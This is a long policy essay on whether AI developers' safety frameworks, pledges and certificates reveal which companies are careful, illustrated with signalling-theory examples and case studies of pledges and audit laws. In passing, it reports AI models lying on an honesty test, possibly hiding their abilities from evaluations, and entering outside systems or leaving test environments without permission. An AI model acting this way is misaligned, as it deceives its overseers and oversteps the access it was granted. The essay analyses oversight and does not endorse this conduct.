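Experts notice things that others would miss. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the 2025 version clearly better than the old one, but noted that the sections on safeguards generally did not say how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The Stelling study credited xAI's framework with the best published account of how someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, but gave it the lowest score for risk treatment, 5%. The framework also gave no details of how xAI protects its models from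 theft. An expert would see at once that xAI had described the danger much better than its defences.

Close reading is less useful for confirming that a good framework is genuine, because a careless company can copy a well-written clause as easily as a poor one, and experts who publish their criteria show it which clauses to copy. As with cheap talk, a larger vocabulary doesn't help readers tell companies apart if every company can easily use the most trusted words. Once companies have learned what graders want, readers may still learn something about a developer from a missing clause, but very little from one that is present.

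Experts can learn more when a framework leads to an event they can observe. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "critical" cybersecurity level in its framework. The framework requires safeguards at that level even during development, so outsiders could now ask about a specific obligation. This is better evidence than the threshold alone, but it is not conclusive. The announcement also signaled to potential customers that the model was exceptionally capable, which may have benefited OpenAI.

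### The charge of unjustified confidence

Experts who could perfectly tell careful developers from careless ones might still overestimate how safe the best ones are. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that the frameworks as a group suggest far more understanding than anyone has. They examined the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as they stood in early 2025. They published the essay through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, but they speak only for themselves.

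They complain first that none of the five companies estimated the probability of catastrophe or stated how much risk would remain after its safeguards. NASA, by contrast, often publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure and the levels at which it would stop. They also complain that the companies guard against a list of foreseeable dangers, whereas a mature industry would assume it had missed something important. Anthropic, for instance, promised a compelling case that it had examined every substantial danger, but it excluded highly persuasive AI from its commitments because it did not understand the subject well enough.

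Collman and colleagues also object to how companies treat test results. A test can show that a model can do something, but failing to find an ability does not prove that the model lacks it, especially if the model can hide its abilities. They illustrated this by inserting the missing qualifications into the companies' sentences. Where Google DeepMind had described its approach to models that "pose risks of severe harm", they changed the wording to models that "we assess to" pose such risks.

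The Stelling study's findings support much of this, particularly the near-zero scores for finding unknown dangers and the lack of any stated probability of harm. Developers are more candid in some newer clauses. Anthropic now promises to assess the risk that remains after its safeguards and to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. Google DeepMind notes that its assessments will often be partly subjective. But neither framework requires a numerical estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

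If Collman and colleagues are right, frameworks can mislead outsiders even in a separating equilibrium. A hospital could correctly identify a developer as careful and still think its models much safer than they are, because careful developers also overstate how well they understand the danger. That would be safety-washing under the definition used here, even if everyone who wrote the framework believed it.

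Collman and colleagues want companies to publish their estimates, including guesses, so that others can criticise them. A careless company could invent a reassuring figure as easily as a reassuring sentence, and because catastrophes are rare, it might be years before anyone found out that the figure was wrong. But employees would know if the company's private estimates were higher, and readers could ask why the figure had changed since the last report.

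## Promises that can be revised or ignored

A framework or pledge consists mostly of promises about future conduct. A developer that sincerely means to hold back dangerous models this year may find next year that it would lose its lead over rivals by doing so. Outsiders therefore need to know what would stop it from changing its mind.

### Signals and commitments

A signal reveals something already true of a developer, while a *commitment* changes the developer's later incentives, usually by penalising it for breaking its word. An act can be one without being the other. A company that built an expensive testing laboratory last year may have shown that it takes testing seriously, but it can still ignore the results. If a law made every developer deposit a large sum and forfeit it for launching an untested model, the deposits would change developers' behaviour without revealing which of them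 were careful.

Suppose a developer promises to delay any model that fails a safety test, and a model later fails. The delay would cost 100 in lost business. A careful developer values preventing the harm at 80, so keeping the promise would leave it 20 worse off. A careless developer ignores the harm, so it would be 100 worse off. As in the earlier example, three in ten developers are careful and the prize for being believed careful is 60. Receivers reward the promise when the developer makes it, before any model has failed.

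| Cost of breaking the promise | Careful developers | Careless developers | Belief that a developer that promises is careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Promise, then delay | Do not promise | 1.00 |
| 40 | Promise, then delay | 21% promise, then launch anyway | 0.67 |
| 15 | Promise, then launch anyway | All promise, then launch anyway | 0.30 |

When the penalty for breaking the promise is 70, the promise works as both a signal and a commitment. With a penalty of 40, it still commits careful developers, but it is a weaker signal because some careless developers make it too. With a penalty of 15, it is neither, because even a careful developer would rather accept the penalty than lose 20 by keeping the promise.

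Now suppose the developer can rewrite the promise for 5, the cost of drafting a new version and publishing a blog post. It will never pay 70 to break a promise that it can withdraw for 5, so its decision depends on the cost of the cheapest way out. If rewriting costs nothing, the promise binds neither careful nor careless developers, and both can make it freely. Some developers might care enough about the harm to delay the model anyway, but they would have done so without promising.

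### When reputation gives a promise force

Rewriting a promise usually does a company at least a little harm, because customers, staff and officials may trust it less afterwards. Suppose trust is worth 20 per launch, and the company values each launch at 80% of the one before it. If it lost that trust permanently, it would lose 16 + 12.8 + 10.24 and so on from the next launch on, which adds up to 80. A careful developer would accept a net loss of 20 to avoid that.

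If executives think that the next launch or two will decide who wins the market, they will give later launches much less weight. If that weight is 40% instead of 80%, the same trust is worth only about 13, and the careful developer launches too. Reputation therefore does the least to keep developers to their promises in a close race, which is also when a developer loses the most by keeping a promise to delay.

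Outsiders also have to notice a breach and agree that it is one. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several disputed cases tracked by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. In August 2025, xAI set a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and said the rule did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

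OpenAI made a similar argument about GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model pursuing aims of its own. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. Two outside commentators found the wording clear, but no independent body could settle the dispute before the launch. A company that interprets its own promises can often turn a breach into a disagreement about wording, which damages its reputation less.

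Punishing every revision would also be a mistake. A developer that finds one of its tests useless should replace it, and penalizing that would keep bad tests in use. To judge a revision, outsiders can check whether the developer changed the promise just as it was about to become hard to keep, and whether it adopted anything equally demanding instead. Neither clue is conclusive, because the developer knows more about its reasons than outsiders do.

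### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Their promises included having experts attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour (*red-teaming*), protecting their model weights, and reporting what their models could and could not do. The July 2023 text applied only to models more powerful than any then available. Nobody was assigned to check whether the companies complied.

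In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They searched what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence, leaving out leaks and press reports. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 decisions. The whole team discussed the rest.

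The average company satisfied 53.3% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80.0% and Google with 76.7%, while Apple came last with 13.3%. Average scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
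| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% |

The highest average is misleading because companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically. The eight companies that made such models averaged 83.9%. The lowest average is uncertain because the 17% in the paper's abstract apparently counts Palantir as scoring zero, while the detailed results give it full marks.

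These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about how it protects its weights. Secrecy is less likely to explain why eight companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders, since a reward scheme works only if people know about it. The scoring was also generous in places. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

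All 16 companies signed essentially the same promises, so signing did not indicate whether a company would score 13% or 83%. The timing was more informative, as the first seven signatories averaged 69.0% and the next eight 44.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, those companies were partly promising what they already did, which would make the promise a poor commitment even where they kept it.

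The study cannot establish this, because it did not measure the companies' conduct before they signed and, unlike the research on privacy seals and chemical plants, had no comparison group of companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories of future pledges publicly report what they did to meet each promise, in part so that others can tell whether the pledge changed anything.

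### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's safety framework contained a more demanding promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable.

The company could change this promise through a formal procedure, quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary on the 2024 version. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to propose any change, and the board had to approve it in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. No customer, regulator or other outsider could veto it.

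On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the old structure with recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of the company's own safety plans, and regular risk reports, with some provision for outside review. The company kept only a narrower promise to delay in certain competitive situations. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months later.

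Anthropic (2026) announced that it was keeping what had worked and adding measures to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* identifies two arguments behind the change. The main one is that the risk of catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do. If Anthropic slowed down alone, less responsible companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

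The other argument is about incentives inside the company. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy and later advocated the revision, said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Gallagher reports that Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure.

Karnofsky's argument exposes a weakness in any strict promise that depends on the company's own measurements. In the example, a careless developer would lose 100 by admitting that a model had failed the test. Unless someone found out, it would lose nothing by interpreting the same results favourably. Raising the penalty for launching a failed model would make that interpretation even more tempting. A promise to publish risk reports creates less of this pressure because a bad finding doesn't force a halt, but for the same reason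 it does much less to stop a dangerous launch.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous, and asks how far this amounted to breaking promises. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had expected something similar. They argued in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety promises that reduced their returns. In their view, even a company that began with good motives would have to maximise profit to stay at the frontier.

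Gallagher also criticises how Anthropic responded to a new California law that requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate compliance document, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than the voluntary policy and lacking binding safeguards. This kept the more detailed promises in the document that was easier to change. A careless company would have reason to do this, but so would a careful one that expected to have to revise its policy or had cautious lawyers.

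The revision is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic is careless. A careful developer that believed that pausing alone would make the world more dangerous would also have revised the policy, and a careless one might have kept the promise on paper and never found that a model had crossed a threshold. The case is much better evidence that a good reputation does not make a promise last, since Anthropic had the strongest reputation for safety among the leading developers. Anyone who had taken a job there or supported lighter regulation because of the promise had already helped the company and could not undo that help when the terms changed.

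Anthropic also seems to have lost little reputation relative to its competitors. In July the Future of Life Institute still graded it above OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Outsiders who choose among a few developers can punish one for a broken promise only if another looks better.

### The 2026 White House accord

Gallagher believes Anthropic's promise failed because it applied to Anthropic alone. If so, rivals might do better to promise together. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" here means AI in general. The text fits on one page, with the signatures on another.

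The companies promised four layers of control, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in detail:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
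4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

The accord followed several embarrassing incidents. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. The accord added no legal requirements and set no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

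The accord also doesn't establish who is qualified to act as the outside auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. One developer could hire a demanding evaluator and another could pay for a narrow review by the firm that had designed its controls, and both would have kept the promise. A careless developer could therefore imitate a careful one for the fee of the least demanding auditor it can find. Desai has an interest in stricter rules because her company sells accredited assessments of this kind, but the accord does leave these questions open.

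Some of the promises also resembled earlier ones. Five of the six companies, all except xAI, had signed the 2023 commitments, which included testing by outside experts and stronger internal safety teams. Wang and colleagues found published evidence that all five used outside testers, but they found enough evidence of a properly empowered trust and safety team only at Google. The accord asks for a somewhat different kind of team, but outsiders will have the same difficulty judging whether it has any power.

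All six companies signed the same text, so readers cannot use the signatures to rank them. At most, readers could compare the six with the companies that did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon did not, but there is little evidence that they are less careful. Their published frameworks scored slightly higher than those of xAI and Nvidia in the Stelling study, and Microsoft did much better than Nvidia on the 2023 commitments.

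Two people close to the negotiations interpreted the accord differently, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has argued for slowing down the most advanced AI, called it only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety and credited the president's leadership. If officials share Sacks's view, the signatories may gain lighter regulation before anyone has checked whether they kept their promises. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, interpreted the accord as a decision to continue self-regulation, although the text leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law.

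The accord could still make companies safer, even if it doesn't help anyone compare them. A company that had no outside evaluator would have to find one, and even an undemanding evaluator may notice a problem. Directors who receive regular reports will find it harder to claim that they did not know about a problem. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could eventually make it easier for them to slow down together. So far, though, they have not promised to delay anything. The four layers require them to fix the problems they find, but not to hold back a model until they have.

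Some of the promises have since been given deadlines, which makes them easier to check. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies agreed in early December to form their internal teams, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they "aim to" hold a board committee meeting.

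A missed date would be informative, because a company that cannot hire an auditor in three months has either not tried or not found one willing to accept its terms. Meeting the dates is weaker evidence, because a company can hire an auditor by signing a contract, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company also sets its own minimum standards, much as chemical companies set their own targets under Responsible Care. Of the five steps, the companies explicitly promise to announce only the roadmap, so outsiders may not learn who the auditors are or what they are allowed to examine.

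## Certificates and badges: who pays and what is checked

A developer writes its own framework and interprets its own promises, but it needs someone else to issue a certificate. This should make it harder for a careless developer to look careful, but only to the extent that certifiers reject careless applicants. Most certifiers depend on applicants' fees, which gives them a reason to approve them.

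### What a check adds to the cost of copying

Suppose applying for a certificate costs 10. Careful developers always pass the check, and careless ones pass with probability q. As before, three in ten developers are careful, the prize for being believed careful is 60, and a developer without a certificate gets 40 because receivers assume it is careless.

A careless developer that applies pays a fee of 10 for a chance q of winning the prize, which is worth 60. It won't apply if 60q is at most 10, so the certificate separates careless developers from careful ones as long as the check passes at most one careless applicant in six. The fee can be small because a careless developer would need 1/q attempts on average to get a certificate, at a total cost of 10/q.

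If the check lets half of the careless applicants through, every careless developer applies. Out of 100 developers, 30 careful and 35 careless ones then hold the certificate, so receivers believe a holder is careful with probability 0.46. This is still better than a framework that everyone has copied, which would leave that probability at 0.30.

That calculation assumes each developer gets one attempt. In practice, a developer that fails can often go to another certifier without disclosing the failure. If it can try as often as it likes, a certificate costs it 20 on average, about 86% of careless developers eventually get one, and the belief falls to 0.33.

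| Careless applicants that pass each check | Belief that a holder is careful, one attempt | Same belief, unlimited secret attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 in 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| 3 in 4 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| All | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Secret attempts do the most damage when the check is moderately strict, because a very strict check makes repeated attempts too expensive and a check that everyone passes is worthless anyway. Certifiers could remove the problem by publishing every failed application, but applicants would then prefer certifiers that don't.

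### Why a certifier may check very little

Even a certifier that could identify every careless developer at no cost might choose not to. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Alessandro Lizzeri, 1999) models a monopoly certifier that sets a fee and announces in advance how much it will reveal about the sellers who pay. Under some conditions, the certifier does best by revealing only whether a seller meets a minimum standard.

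Suppose receivers would pay three developers 40, 70 and 100 if they knew how careful each was, and they assume that any developer without a certificate is the worst. A certifier that published exact grades could charge at most 30 without losing the middle developer. It would earn 60 from the better two, and the best developer would keep 70 after the fee. If the certifier instead gave all three the same certificate, receivers would pay each developer 70, the average. Without the certificate a developer would get 40, so each would pay 30 for it. The certifier would earn 90 while revealing nothing about which developers are more careful. It could also earn 90 by excluding the worst developer and charging the other two 45 each, so it has no financial reason to be stricter.

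The certifier has a reason to reject products that are worth less than nothing to buyers, since certifying them would lower the value of every certificate. It therefore sets a low standard that keeps out the worst products and hides the differences among the rest.

Lizzeri also showed that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything. In the example, the best developer keeps 70 of the 100 it deserves if the monopolist grades exactly and 40 if it does not. A rival that offered exact grades for a fee of 10 would attract that developer. Competition has this effect only if receivers know how strictly each certifier grades. If they treat all certificates alike, a developer has no reason to pay for a demanding one.

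In Lizzeri's model, the certifier always applies the rule it announced. Roland Strausz dropped that assumption in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture* (2005), which examines when a certifier will refuse a bribe. A certifier will refuse only if the business from honest certification that it would lose by being caught is worth more than the bribe. Strausz concludes that honest certification may therefore require a higher fee than a monopolist would otherwise charge.

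A careless developer in the worked example would pay up to 60 for a false certificate. Suppose a certifier earns 10 a year from honest work, values each year's earnings at 80% of the previous year's, and would lose all its business once the public discovered a false certificate. Its future earnings are worth 40, so it would take a bribe of 60. If it earned 20 a year, it would have 80 to lose and would refuse. But if two certifiers split that business evenly, each would have only 40 to lose and both could be bribed. Strausz finds that this makes honest certification a natural monopoly, which is in tension with Lizzeri's case for competition.

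Certifiers have a much weaker financial incentive to be honest when false certificates are hard to detect. If the public discovers only one in four, a certifier needs to earn 60 a year for honesty to be more profitable than issuing false certificates. A safety certifier may be in that position if serious AI accidents are rare.

When a developer chooses and pays its assessor, the bribe can be next year's contract or consulting work on the side, and neither party needs to mention a condition. An assessor who fails a client may lose its business. TRUSTe, the privacy-seal company, depended on its customers in the same way.

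### Labels whose standards buyers do not know

Buyers often recognise a label without knowing what standard a product had to meet to get it. *Label Confusion* (Harbaugh, Maxwell and Roussillon, 2011), which uses environmental labels as its main case, finds that even a little uncertainty about the standard can remove much of a label's value, and that this uncertainty does the most harm to products with bad reputations.

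Suppose every developer that can get a label displays it, and buyers think the label is equally likely to be strict, so that only careful developers can get it, or lax, so that anyone can. If buyers think a developer is 70% likely to be careful, seeing the label raises their estimate to 82%. If they think a developer is 10% likely to be careful, seeing the label raises their estimate only to 18%, because they now think the label is probably lax, with the chance that it is strict falling from 50% to 9%. Harbaugh and colleagues call this the Groucho effect, after Groucho Marx's joke about not wanting to join a club that would accept him as a member.

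An unknown but careful startup thus gets the least from a certificate, though it most needs one to prove itself. For the same reason, companies that share a label affect one another's reputations. When a respected developer displays the label, buyers think better of it and so of everyone else who has it, and a disreputable holder has the opposite effect. A certifier therefore has good reason to sign up one or two admired companies first, perhaps at a discount.

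Harbaugh and colleagues also found that adding labels can leave buyers knowing less. A buyer who sees one of ten possible labels has to consider that the seller may have picked the one that was easiest to get. New AI labels can have this effect even if each is well designed.

### The Gujarat experiment

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report the results to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a test of a different arrangement there, which provides unusually direct evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own inspectors.

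The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers left about half under the existing system. For the others, they made several changes at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors partly according to how accurate those repeat measurements showed them to be.

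Under the existing system, auditors often underreported pollution. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust from chimneys), while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest people.

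Plants responded by reducing emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, with most of the reduction coming from the heaviest polluters. This moderate effect came from changing how the auditors were hired and supervised, without changing the legal limits.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the repeat measurements. A policy that copied only one of them might do much less. Gujarat also had two advantages that AI assessors lack. The standard was a number, and another team could check a reading by returning to the same chimney. The regulator could punish plants with bad readings, so accurate readings gave plants a reason to clean up.

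### What an AI certificate covers

The best-known AI certificate is for ISO/IEC 42001, a December 2023 international standard for managing AI. It requires a company to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself, and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls, and a company can leave some out if it records why. The standard has no test that a model must pass and sets no limit on, for example, how often a chatbot may give dangerous medical advice.

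ISO writes standards and does not certify anyone. A company hires a certification body, whose auditors first read the company's documents, then interview staff and look for evidence that people follow the procedures. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year in between. The company proposes which products and offices the certificate covers, so a customer has to read the scope to learn whether it includes what they are buying.

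Amazon's cloud business announced a certificate for several of its AI services in November 2024. Anthropic announced one in January 2025, after an audit by Schellman, whose chief executive later criticised the White House accord for not specifying who counts as an independent auditor. Microsoft has one for its 365 Copilot assistant, and many much smaller companies also have certificates.

To join them, a careless company would have to write procedures, keep records for some months and prepare its staff for interviews. But large companies already have compliance departments that do this for security and privacy, and much of the expense is the same whether or not anyone acts on the risk assessments. The company also sets its own criteria for which risks are acceptable. A developer could assess a serious danger, record that it accepts the danger, and still satisfy the auditor that it had followed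 its procedure. The audits of American chemical companies had a similar gap.

The certificate still has some uses. A company that has never listed its AI systems must do so to get one, and may find a product that nobody was supervising. Business customers may also learn something from a missing certificate once most competitors have one. Among leading developers, though, a certificate is unlikely to separate the careful from the careless, since they can all easily afford the paperwork.

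AIUC-1 is closer to a test of the product. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, publishes this standard for *AI agents*, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as answering customers or changing records. Its requirements cover security, safety, reliability, data and privacy, accountability, and harm to society. The certificate lasts a year, and at least once every three months outside testers must try to make the agent misbehave.

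Frequent retesting makes sense for AI because a company can replace the model inside an agent overnight, which could make last month's result obsolete. Frequent retesting can also make imitation harder. If half of the careless applicants passed each test and the results were independent, only one in sixteen would pass all four quarterly tests, below the one in six at which the certificate in the example separates careful developers from careless ones. But the results are unlikely to be independent. If the testers use similar attacks each quarter, an agent that passed in January will probably pass in April too, and the yearly pass rate for careless applicants will stay near one half. Retesting helps most when the testers use new attacks that the developer does not know in advance.

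The company behind AIUC-1 also wants to insure certified agents. This could give it more reason to test carefully than an ordinary certifier has, because it would have to pay claims if its tests were lax. But an insurer that owes at most a few million dollars under a policy has little financial reason to look for a failure that would cause billions in damage.

Other companies now help applicants prepare. Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risk, announced in September 2026 that it had added AIUC-1 to its product, offering customers a "stronger path to independent audit". If the software helps careless applicants as much as careful ones, it makes imitation easier, and the certificate becomes less informative unless the tests get harder.

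New seals continue to appear. AIQA Global, a Chicago firm that calls itself the first independent AI governance ratings firm, launched the "AIQA Certified Product Seal" in a November press release, *Buyers Can't See How the AI in a Product Is Run* (2026). The headline fairly states the problem that signalling theory describes. But it refers to how a company runs its AI, not whether the product gives safe answers, and a shopper who sees "Certified Product" could easily confuse the two. To judge any such seal, a buyer would need to know who pays for it, what share of applicants fail, and when someone last tested the product.

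### The Delve allegations

In March 2026, a dispute arose over Delve, a startup whose software helps companies obtain security certificates. It raised the question of what happens when one company automates both the applicant's evidence and the path to an auditor. The certificates are mostly reports under SOC 2, an American scheme in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls, and certificates under ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. They cover the protection of data and systems and don't certify that an AI model is safe, although some of Delve's customers were AI startups.

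*Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), by IANS, a firm that advises security departments, reported accusations from an anonymous whistleblower using the name DeepDelver. The whistleblower alleged that Delve fabricated evidence and steered customers to a small group of audit firms that approved reports without proper testing. Some conclusions allegedly existed before the audit period ended, and some reports allegedly marked controls as effective despite missing evidence.

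The accusations drew on a leaked spreadsheet containing hundreds of client reports. An analysis found nearly identical standard passages, with the same grammatical errors, in 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports. All 259 Type II reports, which cover a period of operation, gave the auditor's conclusions in the same words, including a sentence with a word missing.

Delve denied wrongdoing. It said that it does not issue the reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that what the whistleblower called pre-filled evidence was standard templates. It also said customers can choose their own auditors and that the firms in its network are widely used. The IANS account, dated 31 March, reports no finding by a court, a regulator or a professional body.

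The repeated wording is weaker evidence than the count of 493 makes it seem. Auditors often write their opinions in standard language, and a shared mistake shows only that the reports came from the same template, which is consistent with Delve's reply. The claim about timing is more serious, because an auditor who reached a conclusion before the period ended cannot have tested the whole period. Settling that claim would require the auditors' working papers.

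Even if every auditor did the work, a customer comparing two of these companies would learn nothing from the passages their reports shared. Any useful differences would be in the details of what the auditor tested and how, which few customers read. IANS advises companies to ask for written confirmation that the auditor designed and carried out its own tests, and to pick five or ten controls at random and look for the evidence behind them. Any large customer could do this random check, which is a smaller version of the repeat measurements in Gujarat.

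### Plans to accredit the assessors

If buyers cannot judge an assessor, a government could do it for them. California has gone furthest in this direction. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes as a framework for independent audits of AI systems.

SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which would assess the risks of AI systems. The agency must also decide how to suspend organisations that misrepresent their work or have conflicts of interest. Developers don't have to use these organisations, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the framework in his bill as voluntary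 and flexible.

The law lets a developer choose its assessor and pay it at market rates, but forbids payments that depend on the result. A developer unhappy with its result can still take next year's business elsewhere. Each designated organisation must send the state a yearly report on its methods and on changes to its funding and governance, but the report need not include how many applicants failed, so a developer could still make repeated attempts in secret.

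AB 1405 deals with the auditors' own conduct. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and after that date nobody may sell a covered AI audit without registering. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors may not seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would have banned them from accepting a job there for 12 months after the audit, which would have done more to stop auditors from going easy on a future employer.

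Both laws define a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). Such an audit could resemble an ISO/IEC 42001 audit more than a test of a model. The organisations designated under SB 813 need expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems themselves, so they may do more, but the state has not yet decided what it will expect of them.

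Lawmakers also removed parts of SB 813 that would have changed the value of a certificate. The version analysed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) would have protected developers from civil lawsuits over harm caused by a certified model. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes a later, weaker proposal, under which courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit.

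Dropping the legal protection probably made the signal more reliable. The protection would have attracted more imitators by increasing the prize. If it had doubled the prize in the example from 60 to 120, the check would have had to stop 11 in 12 careless applicants instead of 5 in 6. It would also have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier in the state.

Amendments on 24 August also removed the state's duty to write standards for two kinds of audit, which may have been a loss. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had analysed a version that provided for audits of compliance with the law and audits against a more demanding "advanced safety standard". A careful developer could have used the advanced standard to distinguish itself from developers that merely complied.

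The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, welcomed those amendments but still opposed the bill. It objected that applicants would not need a minimum amount of experience, a record of similar work, or independently validated methods, yet a state designation could "convey credibility to customers, courts, and the public". The association has an interest in the outcome because it represents companies that would face audits and prefers that they assess themselves. Its point is still sound, and close to the one Harbaugh and colleagues made about labels. Buyers who do not know what the state requires will have to guess. OpenAI, which the association lists as a member, supported both laws.

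California may go further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), dated 18 November, presents recommendations that the state set baseline standards and require independent safety testing during training, development and deployment. These recommendations are not law. The document also notes that Newsom had ordered agencies to speed up work on the two laws.

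The British government has concentrated on building up the profession. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), issued under the previous government, counted over 524 companies selling AI assurance in the UK and valued the market at about £1.01 billion in 2024. It projected more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI fell. The department planned to bring professional bodies and others together to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills assessors need, as a basis for later certifying individual practitioners. Better training would help with honest mistakes, but it would do little about assessors who expect to lose a client if they report a problem. A government that wants the market to grow may also hesitate to burden the companies that buy assurance.

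Only the American proposal changes who hires the assessor. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). It would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. They compare this with car crash tests and with the oversight of accountants who audit public companies.

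| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | A central pool, at a fixed fee | Two-year trial, results published in 2013 |
| California's SB 813 | The developer | The developer, regardless of the result | Law; criteria due by January 2028 |
| UK roadmap | The developer | The developer | Policy paper, September 2025 |
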